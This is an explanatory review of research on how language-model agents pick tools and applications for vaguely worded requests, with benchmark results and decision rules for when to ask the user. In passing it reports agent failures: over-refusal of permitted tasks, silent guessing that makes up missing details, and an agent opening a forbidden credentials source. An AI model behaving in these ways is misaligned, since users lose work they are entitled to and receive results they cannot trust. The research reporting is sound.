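# How well language models infer which applications and tools a vague goal needs

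## What it means to map a goal to tools

People usually tell an AI system what result they want, such as a summary of last month's spending or a meeting moved to Friday. They seldom say which program holds the data or which operations to use. Mapping a goal to tools means working out, from the request and a list of available applications and operations, which ones the job needs and which must come first.

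A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text and cannot by itself open a calendar or send a message. To do such things, it calls tools, which are single operations such as "search calendar". An application is a program or service, such as a spreadsheet or a mail service, and usually offers many tools. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before it takes the next step.

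### How a model sees and calls a tool

The model receives each tool as a short piece of structured text containing a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and marks which are required. The usual teaching example is a weather tool called `get_weather`, which requires a location and optionally accepts a unit of temperature. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a complete call to such a tool. The developer's program sends the model the tool's definition and a question about the weather in Paris. The model responds with a structured request that names `get_weather` and gives Paris as the location. The program runs the operation and passes the result, 25 degrees, to the model, which then writes its reply or calls another tool. An agent is a loop that repeats this exchange until the model stops requesting calls.

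Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model receives a tool's definition and results but never its code. Except for a few tools it saw in training, the model knows only what a developer wrote about a tool before first calling it, so the wording matters. Anthropic's *Define tools* compares two descriptions of a stock-price tool. The poor one reads "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good one adds that the tool covers companies on major US exchanges, returns the latest trade price in dollars and gives no other information about the company. A model given only the poor description can't tell that the tool won't work for a share listed in Tokyo. For the same reason, OpenAI recommends an "intern test", in which developers check whether a person could use the function correctly with only the text the model gets.

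Much recent research gives models tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting applications to models. An MCP server is a program that offers an application's tools. Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a client program sends the server a `tools/list` request to get the tool definitions, and later a `tools/call` request for whichever tool the model has picked. If a user has connected several servers, the AI application combines all their tools into one registry, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, so the model gets a single list in which only the names and descriptions show which application each tool belongs to. Names need to be unique only within a server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. Anthropic advises developers to include the service in the tool's name, as in `github_list_prs`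 or `slack_send_message`.

One application can offer dozens of tools, so a model that chooses the right application can still choose the wrong tool. The experiments in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) used a server for Slack, the workplace chat service, with 34 tools, and one for GitHub, the code-hosting service, with 31. *MCP-Bench* (2025) used 28 servers with 250 tools in total, ranging from one to 35 per server.

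### Three kinds of vagueness

The request "get my team ready for Thursday's client visit" is vague in three ways. It names no tools. It doesn't identify the client or the people on the team. It also leaves the desired result open, because "ready" could mean a slide deck in everyone's inbox, a rehearsal, or a booked room and lunch. These problems have different remedies, but research on "vague" or "fuzzy" requests often treats them as one.

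When a request leaves out only the names of the tools, the goal is clear and the agent can choose tools from the catalogue without asking the user for more information. Missing details are harder, because the agent can look some of them up (the calendar probably identifies the client) but only the user knows others. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a user who types "What's the weather?" without naming a place. Claude may ask for the location or fill in "New York, NY" on its own, and Anthropic describes its Opus models as much more likely to ask than its Sonnet models. A wrong guess can have effects that remain after the user supplies the missing detail. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist but forgot to name the company. The model guessed Apple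 and added it. When the user then specified Zeta Corp, the model added that too but left Apple on the list.

Other requests leave the result itself open. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) gives the example "take care of this email", which could mean summarizing it, drafting a reply, sending one, archiving the message, deleting it or flagging it for later. Each reading needs different tools, so no choice of tools is right or wrong until the goal is settled. The paper calls it wrong-goal execution when an agent runs a valid sequence of tools toward something the user did not want. On the paper's 120 test tasks, many of them ambiguous by design, this happened in 19.4% of runs when the system always acted on its most likely reading.

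*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, divides requests more finely. It separates the level of a request (an end state or a concrete operation) from the gaps in it, and sorts the gaps by what the user has in mind. The user may be content with any reasonable choice, may have a definite answer but not have said it, or may not have formed an answer yet. In the client-visit request, the font on the slides is probably a gap of the first kind, and asking about it would waste the user's time. The user knows who the client is but hasn't said. The user may not have thought through what "ready" means, in which case a couple of concrete proposals would help more than a bare question. The review covers creative work such as writing, coding and design, but the distinction applies just as well to office errands.

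Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often omit tool names but leave little else for the model to infer. The prompts in *MCP-Atlas* (2026) avoid naming any server, tool or parameter, but each has a fixed list of facts that a correct answer must contain. The model sees 15 tools on average and needs about four; the others are distractors, which look relevant but aren't needed. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) uses prompts written by a model that was told to produce a "fuzzy user request" by removing tool names but keeping paths, file names, web addresses and identifiers, so the goal stays clear. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) also omits other details. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent must enter information into a Notion database without being told the format, which it must infer from existing entries. The designers made sure that the environment always determines such missing details.

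High scores on such tests show that a model can find the right tools for a clear goal, but they provide little evidence about whether it would notice that a goal is unclear. This limits what one can conclude from most results on tool choice.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the distinction matters. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or absent. Five mid-2026 models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families ran every version in four different harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and runs the loop), for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context mostly made the work longer, adding an average of 66,600 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run with no gain in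 success. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

Two features of the design inflate these figures somewhat. Nobody answered agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly paused to ask one counted as not having finished. The scoring also held agents to rules that the incomplete versions had left out. Still, an agent that lacks a constraint will typically finish the job and break the rule, and a test that checks only the finished job will miss the violation. *LHAW* (2026) reaches a similar division by a different method. It examined what was missing when agents failed on 33 tasks and sorted the gaps into four categories, which were goal, constraint, input and context.

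### The task as a graph

The required tools can be listed only once the intended result is specified. Suppose the user wants every team member to get an email before Thursday with a slide deck updated for this client. That goal needs five tools: calendar search, file search, contact lookup, slide editing and email. These tools are the required set, which means the goal cannot be met if any of them is missing.

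The tools also have to run in a workable order, which a directed graph can represent well. The formulation below follows *AppSelectBench* (2025), a Microsoft benchmark on choosing applications, and extends it to individual tools. Given a goal U and a catalogue T = {t₁, …, tₙ}, the task is to produce a graph G = (V, E). Each node in V is one use of an application or tool from T, so a tool that runs twice appears twice. Each edge (a, b) in E means that b depends on a, either because b uses a's output or because a must happen first for some other reason.

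For the client visit, calendar search comes first and yields the client's name. File search needs that name to find the existing deck, slide editing needs the deck, and email needs the edited deck. Contact lookup turns "my team" into addresses and depends on none of these, so it can run at any point before the email. The graph therefore has a chain of four nodes and a fifth that joins at the end:

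calendar search → file search → slide editing → email ← contact lookup

Some edges come from the software and don't appear in the request. In an example from the MCP specification, a shop's server has a tool `add_item` that needs a basket number, which only `create_basket` can provide. A shopper who wants to buy a kettle will not mention creating a basket. `create_basket` is a prerequisite tool, one that must run first because a later tool needs its output or the state it creates.

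An agent need not draw the whole graph before it starts. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as a series of decisions. At each step t, the model uses the history so far, hₜ, to choose an action aₜ, which is either to call a tool with particular inputs or to finish with an answer. The result of each call joins the history and informs the next decision. On this view, the graph constrains the agent's path, which must pass through the required nodes and respect the edges. The paper does not list asking the user a question as a separate action. Suresh Babu and Shukla add it, treating a question as a tool whose output is the missing piece of the goal. Asking then becomes a step in the graph, and omitting it counts as an error just as omitting the file search does.

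### Six errors

An agent can go wrong in six ways on this task.

| Error | In the client-visit example |
|---|---|
| No tool used | The agent writes a page of general advice on hosting clients. |
| Wrong tool | It searches the public web for the deck instead of the company's files. |
| Missing tool | It never looks up contacts and has no addresses for the email. |
| Superfluous tool | It does everything required and also runs a web search that nobody needed. |
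| Wrong order | It sends the deck and edits it afterwards. |
| Acting when it should have asked | The calendar shows two client visits on Thursday, and it prepares for one of them without checking. |

### Precision, recall, F1 and exact match

Most studies score a choice of tools by comparing the chosen set with the required set. Precision (P) is the share of chosen tools that were required. Recall (R) is the share of required tools that were chosen. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Exact match is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

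Suppose a model picks calendar search, file search, email and web search. Three of its four choices were required, so precision is 3/4. It found three of the five required tools, so recall is 3/5. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67, and exact match is 0. Web search counts as superfluous rather than wrong because it did not replace file search. The task fails because of the two missing tools, since the model can't update the deck without slide editing or send it to the team without contact lookup.

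F1 gives equal weight to picking an unneeded tool and missing a required one, but a user would not. A model that picks all five required tools plus an unneeded web search has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.91. A model that picks four of the five and leaves out email has a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/5, for an F1 of 0.89. The scores are nearly equal, but only the first model can deliver the deck.

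Recall also doesn't measure how often a model finds every required tool. If a model finds each of five required tools with a probability of 0.9, and its misses are independent, it finds all five in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases. An agent working in a loop can sometimes repair an omission. For example, it may discover halfway through that it needs an address and call contact lookup then, but only if contact lookup is on the list of tools it sees.

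A superfluous tool usually wastes some time and money, which is the reason *M^3-Bench* (2025) gives for measuring precision. But an unneeded call can do more harm than a missing one if it sends, deletes or shares something, or reads protected data. In AM-Bench, an agent that set up a directory's permissions correctly still failed on compliance if it had opened a forbidden source of credentials while doing so.

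Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. *ToolSearcher* (2026) counts an exact match when the set of tools is right. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026) also requires the tools to be correctly arranged in steps, and it ignores order only within a group of tools that can run in parallel. This standard is stricter, so the two papers' exact-match scores are not directly comparable.

The score also depends on which set of tools counts as required. If the email tool can find colleagues' addresses by itself, contact lookup is unnecessary and four tools are enough. The model above would then have a recall of 3/4 instead of 3/5 with no change in its behavior. Any sufficient set ought to count, because benchmarks that accept only one combination mark some good answers as mistakes. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) lists several valid combinations for each request and keeps the best score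 on each measure.

Comparing the tools a model chose with the correct set does not show whether the model used them in the right order or asked the questions it needed to. If exact match compares only the sets, a model that chooses the right five tools scores 1 on all four measures even when it emails the deck before editing it, or prepares the team for the wrong one of Thursday's two visits because it did not ask which was meant.

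## Deciding whether to act, ask or answer without a tool

Before picking a particular tool, an agent decides whether to use a tool, ask the user a question, answer directly, or report that no available tool can do the job. In the client-visit example, it can search the calendar with a tool, but it may need to ask which of Thursday's two visits the user means. It should answer directly if the user only wants to know what an agenda usually contains. If it has no email tool, it should say that it can't send the deck.

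*When2Call* (2025) tests these options with multiple-choice questions. Every question depends on current information, a database or something similar, so a direct answer is always a fabrication. The model should call a tool if a suitable one is available and the request includes all the required inputs. It should ask if an input is missing, and say that it can't help if no tool fits. The format makes scoring quick, but it also lists asking a question as an option, which a real request never does.

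Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options in *RealControlBench*. They kept 3,109 cases, of which 1,226 need a tool call, 873 need a question to the user and 1,010 have no suitable tool. Among three small open models, Qwen3-8B decided correctly 32% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 26% and Gemma-2-9B 39%. Choosing at random among the three actions would be right a third of the time, although the score also requires valid tool names and inputs. Instructions describing the wanted behavior raised the models' scores to 41%, 41% and 66%, respectively.

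The researchers then supplied the missing input or tool and checked whether the model made the right tool call. Even with the instructions, the models got both steps right in only 24.5%, 20.8% and 45.3% of cases. Models of this size are far less capable than the leading ones, so the percentages don't carry over to current products. They do show that an agent must use the answer correctly as well as ask the right question.

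### Hidden intent in ordinary conversation

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, ran a much broader comparison, testing 57 models from 2025 and earlier on a benchmark called WildToolBench. The researchers studied logs of real users to see how people phrase requests, then used language models to draft dialogues in the same style. Human experts rewrote the drafted user messages, which were too orderly, and checked every expected tool call. The benchmark has 256 dialogues with four tasks each (1,024 in total) and draws on about 1,600 publicly available operations.

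The user messages in these tasks leave intent unstated in three ways. Some give only part of the information because the rest came up earlier. Others use a pronoun or a fragment, as when a user who has just asked about the weather in Beijing writes "How about Shanghai?" In the rest, the missing detail came up more than two turns earlier, and no model exceeded 50% on these long-range tasks. The conversation already contains the missing detail in all three cases, so asking for it is also a mistake.

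A quarter of the tasks need one tool, a quarter need several, a quarter need a question to the user, and a quarter need no tool. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of seven of the better-known models completed correctly.

| Model | One tool | Several tools | Ask the user | No tool | All tasks | All four tasks in a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 94.9 | 61.0 | 14.5 |
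| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 36.3 | 46.9 | 86.7 | 56.3 | 14.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.2 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 80.5 | 56.5 | 12.5 |
| o1 | 54.3 | 39.1 | 48.0 | 93.8 | 58.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok-4 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 33.6 | 66.0 | 50.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 34.4 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 84.4 | 49.1 | 5.9 |

Gemini 2.0 Thinking was the best of all 57 models at asking, but it still failed to ask on almost half the tasks that required a question. Models that got these tasks wrong often called a tool instead. High scores in the "no tool" column need careful interpretation, because a model that rarely makes a usable call will do well on tasks that don't need one. Hammer2.1-1.5B, a very small model trained for tool use, had the top score in that column, 96.1%, but got only 4.7% of single-tool tasks and 1.2% of the asking tasks right.

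Accuracy also fell as the dialogue went on. Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed 78.1% of the tasks that came first in a dialogue and 50.4% of those that came fourth. Accuracy was also lower in dialogues that switched more often between types of task, in some cases by as much as 30 points. Yu and colleagues attribute part of this to models' tendency to repeat their previous type of action. A model that has just called a tool is more likely to call another, even when the next message needs a question or a plain reply.

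The researchers divided tasks that needed several tools into those whose calls can run in parallel, those whose calls must run in sequence, and mixtures of the two. GPT-4.1 had the best overall result, at 44.1%, but the best score on the mixtures was only 25%. Scores on the purely sequential tasks move in steps of 6.25 points, which implies there were only about 16 such tasks, so the ranking of models on them means little. The researchers also measured how often a model took the shortest path, making calls in parallel wherever it could. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 39.1% of the multi-tool tasks but took the shortest path on none of them, probably because it made its calls one at a time. That makes the user wait longer, but it isn't an error in choosing tools.

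### What the 15% figure measures

The best-known result of WildToolBench is that no model scores above 15%. That score counts a dialogue only if the model gets all four tasks right. If errors are independent, a model that completes 61% of tasks will complete all four in about 14% of dialogues (0.61⁴). Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed 61.0% of tasks and 14.5% of dialogues. GPT-5 completed 49.1% of tasks, so the same calculation gives 5.8% of dialogues, and its measured score is 5.9%.

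The expected and actual pass rates do not always match so closely. By this calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should pass 6.4% of dialogues, but it passed 11.3%, which means that its errors were concentrated in fewer dialogues. For the leading models, though, the share of dialogues passed mostly follows from a task accuracy of 50% to 60%. By the same calculation, a model would need to complete 84% of tasks to pass half the dialogues.

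The stricter score is useful because users want the whole conversation to go well, but it is a poor basis for comparison with other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-5's 5.9% with its 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents on one task per conversation. GPT-5's task accuracy of 49.1% is the right figure to compare with the 96.7%. The gap is still very large, and it supports their main point that ordinary, loosely worded conversation is hard for these models.

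### Refusing too much and acting too soon

Two models with similar overall scores can fail in opposite ways. Yu and colleagues use Gemini 2.0 Thinking as an example of a cautious model and Grok-4 as an example of an eager one. Refusals made up 24.6% of Gemini's errors and 3.7% of Grok's, while wrong tool choices made up 8.0% of Gemini's errors and 24.1% of Grok's.

These are shares of each model's errors, and the two models made different numbers of errors, so task counts are easier to compare. Gemini failed 399 of the 1,024 tasks, 98 of them by refusing and 32 by picking a wrong tool. Grok failed 511, with 19 refusals and 123 wrong tools. The wrong-tool category is labelled "Wrong Name / Missing Info", so it probably also includes calls a model made before it had the details it needed. Grok's low score on the asking tasks, 33.6% against Gemini's 52.3%, is consistent with that.

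The eager model is the better assistant if the tools only read data, but if they send messages or spend money, its 123 wrong calls are much more worrying than the cautious model's 98 refusals. GPT-5 shows a different pattern, in which 31.7% of its errors are redundant calls.

### When no available tool fits

Unlike WildToolBench, CAR-bench, a 2026 benchmark by Kirmayr and colleagues, has a separate category for requests that the available tools cannot satisfy. As *TRACE* (2026) describes it, the agent is an in-car assistant with 58 connected tools and 19 rules. In one group of tasks, the designers removed a tool, an input or a result that the task requires, and the agent passes only if it acknowledges what is missing. Tasks in another group are deliberately ambiguous, and the agent should resolve the ambiguity itself where possible and ask the driver only when necessary. *Policy as Code*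 (2026) reports 254 public tasks, and the main score counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all three runs.

A missing capability is harder to handle in the middle of a job than at the start. Cai and colleagues tested this with 600 longer conversations in which tool calls change a simulated environment. Of these, 200 lacked a needed input, 200 lacked a needed tool, and the rest were ordinary tasks. A model passed if it carried out the task correctly and, where something was missing, paused to ask or explain instead of calling a tool too early. Without extra instructions, Qwen3-8B passed 8.3%, Llama-3.1-8B 3.0% and Gemma-2-9B 0.5%. These totals combine all three groups, so the pass rate for missing tools alone is unclear, and there is still less evidence on missing tools than on asking.

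Sometimes the right tool exists but the request can't be fulfilled. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to exchange a shirt for a larger size that turns out to be sold out. The agent should report this and offer an alternative, such as a refund. It would be wrong to pick another size without telling the user, or to stop without explanation.

Some failures in MCP-Atlas come from the opposite mistake, in which an agent calls no tool although suitable ones are available. An agent that gives up too readily would do well on CAR-bench's missing-tool tasks but badly on MCP-Atlas, so a fair test of abstention has to include both requests that the available tools can meet and requests that they can't.

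### What the model's internal activity shows

These results don't explain why models choose badly. A model might have no usable information about whether a task needs a tool, or it might have that information and fail to act on it. Researchers can investigate this in open models by reading their hidden states, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on tasks with easy, medium and hard versions. Multiplying 235 by 48 is an easy task, while a hard one might involve arithmetic on numbers in the trillions, for which a model needs a calculator. The models called tools far too often, each making between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone.

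Telling a model that tools are expensive reduced the number of calls, including useful ones. With Qwen3-4B, saving one call per task lowered accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones. Making the model reason about whether it needed a tool before acting helped some models a little and made others much worse. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described the call it would make but then never produced a valid one.

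The researchers first made each model answer every task without tools. They labeled the tasks that model failed as needing a tool and the rest as not needing one. They then recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. They trained the probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others.

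Across the six models, the probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needed a tool than to a random task that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Some of that could come from features that make hard tasks easy to spot, such as very long numbers or invented names. But the probe also reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91 within the medium tasks, where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. So the hidden states carry information about what this particular model can do without tools, as well as how difficult a task looks.

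The probe can also be used to reduce tool calls. In a test of this, it selected a short opening sentence for the model's reply, stating either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and the model continued from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. The best prompting method with similar accuracy cut tool calls by 4.2%.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, changed the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to *write* a function and answered in text when asked to *discuss* the same function. They averaged the difference in hidden states at layer 24 across 300 pairs to get a single direction. When they added this direction to the hidden states for a "discuss" request, the model began a tool call, and when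 they subtracted it from those for a "write" request, the model no longer called a tool.

Beyond those verbs, the direction switched calls on and off for web search, database queries and email. The researchers then tested 160 requests that had led to a tool call but contained no action verb, such as questions that begin "Is it true that". Subtracting the direction stopped the call in 93.1% of them. The direction had less control in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls and adding it started a call on 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text.

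Gong and colleagues also found that the part of the prompt that shows the model how to format a call is enough to produce the bias toward calling tools. Verbs such as "discuss" then work by suppressing this existing tendency. This would help explain why the models in Sun and colleagues' study used tools on sums they could do in one step.

Neither study shows that a model's internal activity identifies the right tool. The direction controls whether the reply opens with a tool call, but Gong and colleagues did not score whether the model called the correct tool. Sun and colleagues' tasks come with tools made for them, and their label records only whether the model could do the task without tools. For the client visit, such a probe would presumably indicate that a tool is needed, but it wouldn't distinguish calendar search from contact lookup, or a detail the agent can look up from one it has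 to ask for. Probes also require access to hidden states, which companies don't have when they build on a closed model through its public interface.

### Looking up, inferring and asking

An agent can look up a missing detail, ask the user for it, or infer it from what the user has done before. Each method can fail in a different way.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests lookups in isolation, using 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone in which agents can't ask questions. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can share a podcast, one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods isn't enough, because the phone's sound balance is set far to the right and its mono setting is off. Each listener would hear half the sound, and one of them would barely hear anything. The user doesn't mention these settings, but an agent that reads them will find the problem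 and can fix it.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, followed by GPT-5 at 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 39.5%. The test includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the scores are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating how often agents fail in daily use. Three patterns recurred in 156 partly successful runs where the agent could have found what it needed. Agents acted on what they first saw without checking further, switched on a feature but not the settings it depends on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. In the first pattern, agents failed to call a tool that only reads information, which would have taken almost no effort.

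*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate step before any tool call, in which the system writes down the literal request, the needs that may lie behind it, and a score from 0 to 1 for the gap between the two. The score sets the maximum number of lookups. For example, someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. For this request, the system gives a moderately high score, looks up her status as well as her location, and reports that she is busy.

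On 100 such questions in a simulated town, the system's answers covered 0.804 of the unstated need on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.733 for an ordinary agent that could make up to three calls. An ablation showed that the gain came from the limit on lookups. Coverage rose to 0.827 without the system's shortlist of recommended tools, which sometimes ranked a plausible but weaker tool, such as one that lists people nearby, above the one that held the answer. The system was therefore more reliable at recognizing that it should look further than at choosing the right tool.

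The gap score is only a rough trigger, since questions with higher scores benefited less from extra lookups (a correlation of −0.33). Human raters who could see the true state of the town rated the system's answers less factually accurate than the ordinary agent's, partly because the system tended to add details beyond what it had found. The size of the gain may not carry over to real applications, because the main tests used one small model, GPT-4o mini, as both agent and judge, and the town has only five inhabitants.

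*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Apple and Ohio State University, provides the most direct evidence on inferring and asking. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 applications and receives a log of 3,051 past events in the life of one fictional user. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out details, and by design every missing detail has exactly one source. For the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but nothing in the log gives the time or the number of guests, so the agent has to ask.

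The table gives the results in percent. "Actions" is the share of required operations that the agent carried out, even if it got the details wrong. "Inferred" and "ask-only" are the shares of each type of detail that it got right. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its requests for information that obtained a new ask-only detail.

| Model | Full success | Actions | Inferred | Ask-only | Recall | Precision |
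|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

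These 2026 models operate the phone well. Claude Opus 5 carried out over 90% of the required operations but fully satisfied the user on fewer than half the tasks. Each task contains an average of 0.89 details that only the user knows, but the agents contacted the user between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task. About a quarter to two fifths of their questions were unnecessary.

Ning and colleagues read failed runs and found two ways that agents fail to ask about missing details. In a silent guess, the agent notices that a detail is missing and makes it up. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning, then decided against it. In a silent default, the agent never notices that there is a choice. One agent was told to book a round trip but given no dates, and it accepted the dates the application had already filled in. Checking the agent's confidence might catch a silent guess, but it can't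 catch a silent default, because the agent isn't uncertain.

Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when they could see that the user's preferred option was unavailable. A longer history helped them infer details but not recognize when they couldn't. Qwen3.8-27B's score on inferable details rose from 35% to 63% when it had the 50 most relevant events from the log. But it asked about only 21.2% of the ask-only details when it had the complete log, down from 33.6% without any history.

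The researchers also tried a simple remedy, a separate phase before the task in which the agent looks for gaps that the history can't fill and asks about them. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and its full success from 39.2% to 53.8%. Qwen3.8-27B's success rose from 26.2% to 35.4%. The added phase also led to more needless questions, and Sonnet's precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Models can evidently find most of the missing details when they are required to look for them.

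Chen and colleagues' AppWorld-UL, from July 2026, supports the same conclusion. It has 516 tasks across nine simulated applications, including shopping and music, with more than 475 operations. Each task contains at least one point where the agent must ask, report that something is impossible, or get approval. A simulated user answers only questions about details the designers removed, and otherwise replies with something like "Please decide it yourself". Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the user's missing knowledge at the start, its score rose to 78.1%. So 36 of the 58 points it lost came from dealing with the user, and the other 22 came from everything else, including choosing and using the tools.

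### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of an agent. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule from decision theory, under which the agent asks only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

Let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) the value of taking action a in that case. An agent that acts now should choose the action with the highest expected value, which is worth

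V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).

If the agent asks question q instead, it may get any of several answers y, each with a probability p(y), and each answer changes its beliefs to b_y. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent asks a question q when its value of information, VoI(q), is greater than c, the burden the question places on the user. If several questions meet this condition, the agent asks the one whose value exceeds its burden by the most, updates its beliefs from the answer and repeats the calculation.

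The formula becomes very simple when an answer would settle the matter. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability e, a wrong guess costs L, and a right one costs nothing. Acting now has an expected cost of eL. Asking removes that cost and adds c. So the agent should ask if

e × L > c, or equivalently e > c/L.

The figures below are invented for the client-visit example, assuming that answering a question takes two minutes of the user's time and attention.

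| Open point | Chance that the guess is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font on the slides | 50% | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | Choose one |
| Which of Thursday's two visits | 20% | 45 minutes | 9 minutes | Ask |
| Which of two colleagues named Sam, for a draft email | 10% | 3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | Write the draft |
| The same, for sending a confidential deck | 10% | 120 minutes | 12 minutes | Ask |

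The agent is least certain about the font, but it shouldn't ask about it. The two rows about Sam involve the same uncertainty but lead to opposite decisions, because a user can correct a draft but can't take back a sent email. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% confident" would get at least one of these cases wrong. Often the agent can also do everything up to the irreversible step and ask only then.

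With Suresh Babu and Shukla's ambiguous requests, acting on the most likely reading went wrong in 19.4% of runs. When requests are this ambiguous, a two-minute question that settles the goal saves time on average if a mistake would waste more than about ten minutes.

Dong and colleagues tested their full method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and using a confidence threshold, both of which must be retuned for each task and each penalty for asking.

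Later papers refine the parts of the formula. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases the cost term on length, so it is zero for a short question with a short answer and rises as the messages grow. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gives agents planning problems that a solver can solve exactly, so researchers can compute the value of each missing fact and judge objectively whether a question was worth asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no informational value if its answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options. Permissions matter because an agent may be certain what the user wants and still need approval, for instance if the price has gone up since the request. The simple version of the rule does not cover that case, so approval needs a separate rule.

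When the agent asks also matters. Asking which client is visiting is more useful before the agent edits the deck than afterwards, when the work may already be wasted. Some questions have to come later, because the agent doesn't know about the second visit until it reads the calendar. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that theories of clarification predict such effects, but that they had not been measured for agents on long tasks.

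The rule's weak point is e, which in practice the model estimates itself. If the agent accepts a pre-filled date without noticing that it is a choice, it treats e as zero and never asks, however much is at stake. One safeguard is to list the inputs of any call that sends, deletes, shares or pays, and record where each value came from. The agent can go ahead with values that came from the user's words or a lookup. For a default or a guess, it should first try a lookup, which is usually easier than asking, and then compare e × L with c. None of these studies tested this exact procedure, but the clarification phase in iPrefBench works similarly.

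In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 contacted the user 1.37 times per task with the extra phase, compared with 0.24 times without it. It also completed 14.6 more tasks in every hundred, so each additional success took about eight additional messages. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figure is about seven. If each message takes two minutes, asking before every task is worthwhile when a failed task would take up more than about a quarter of an hour of the user's time. When a failure would take up less, the agent should ask only about the details that pass the test above.

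## Choosing the application

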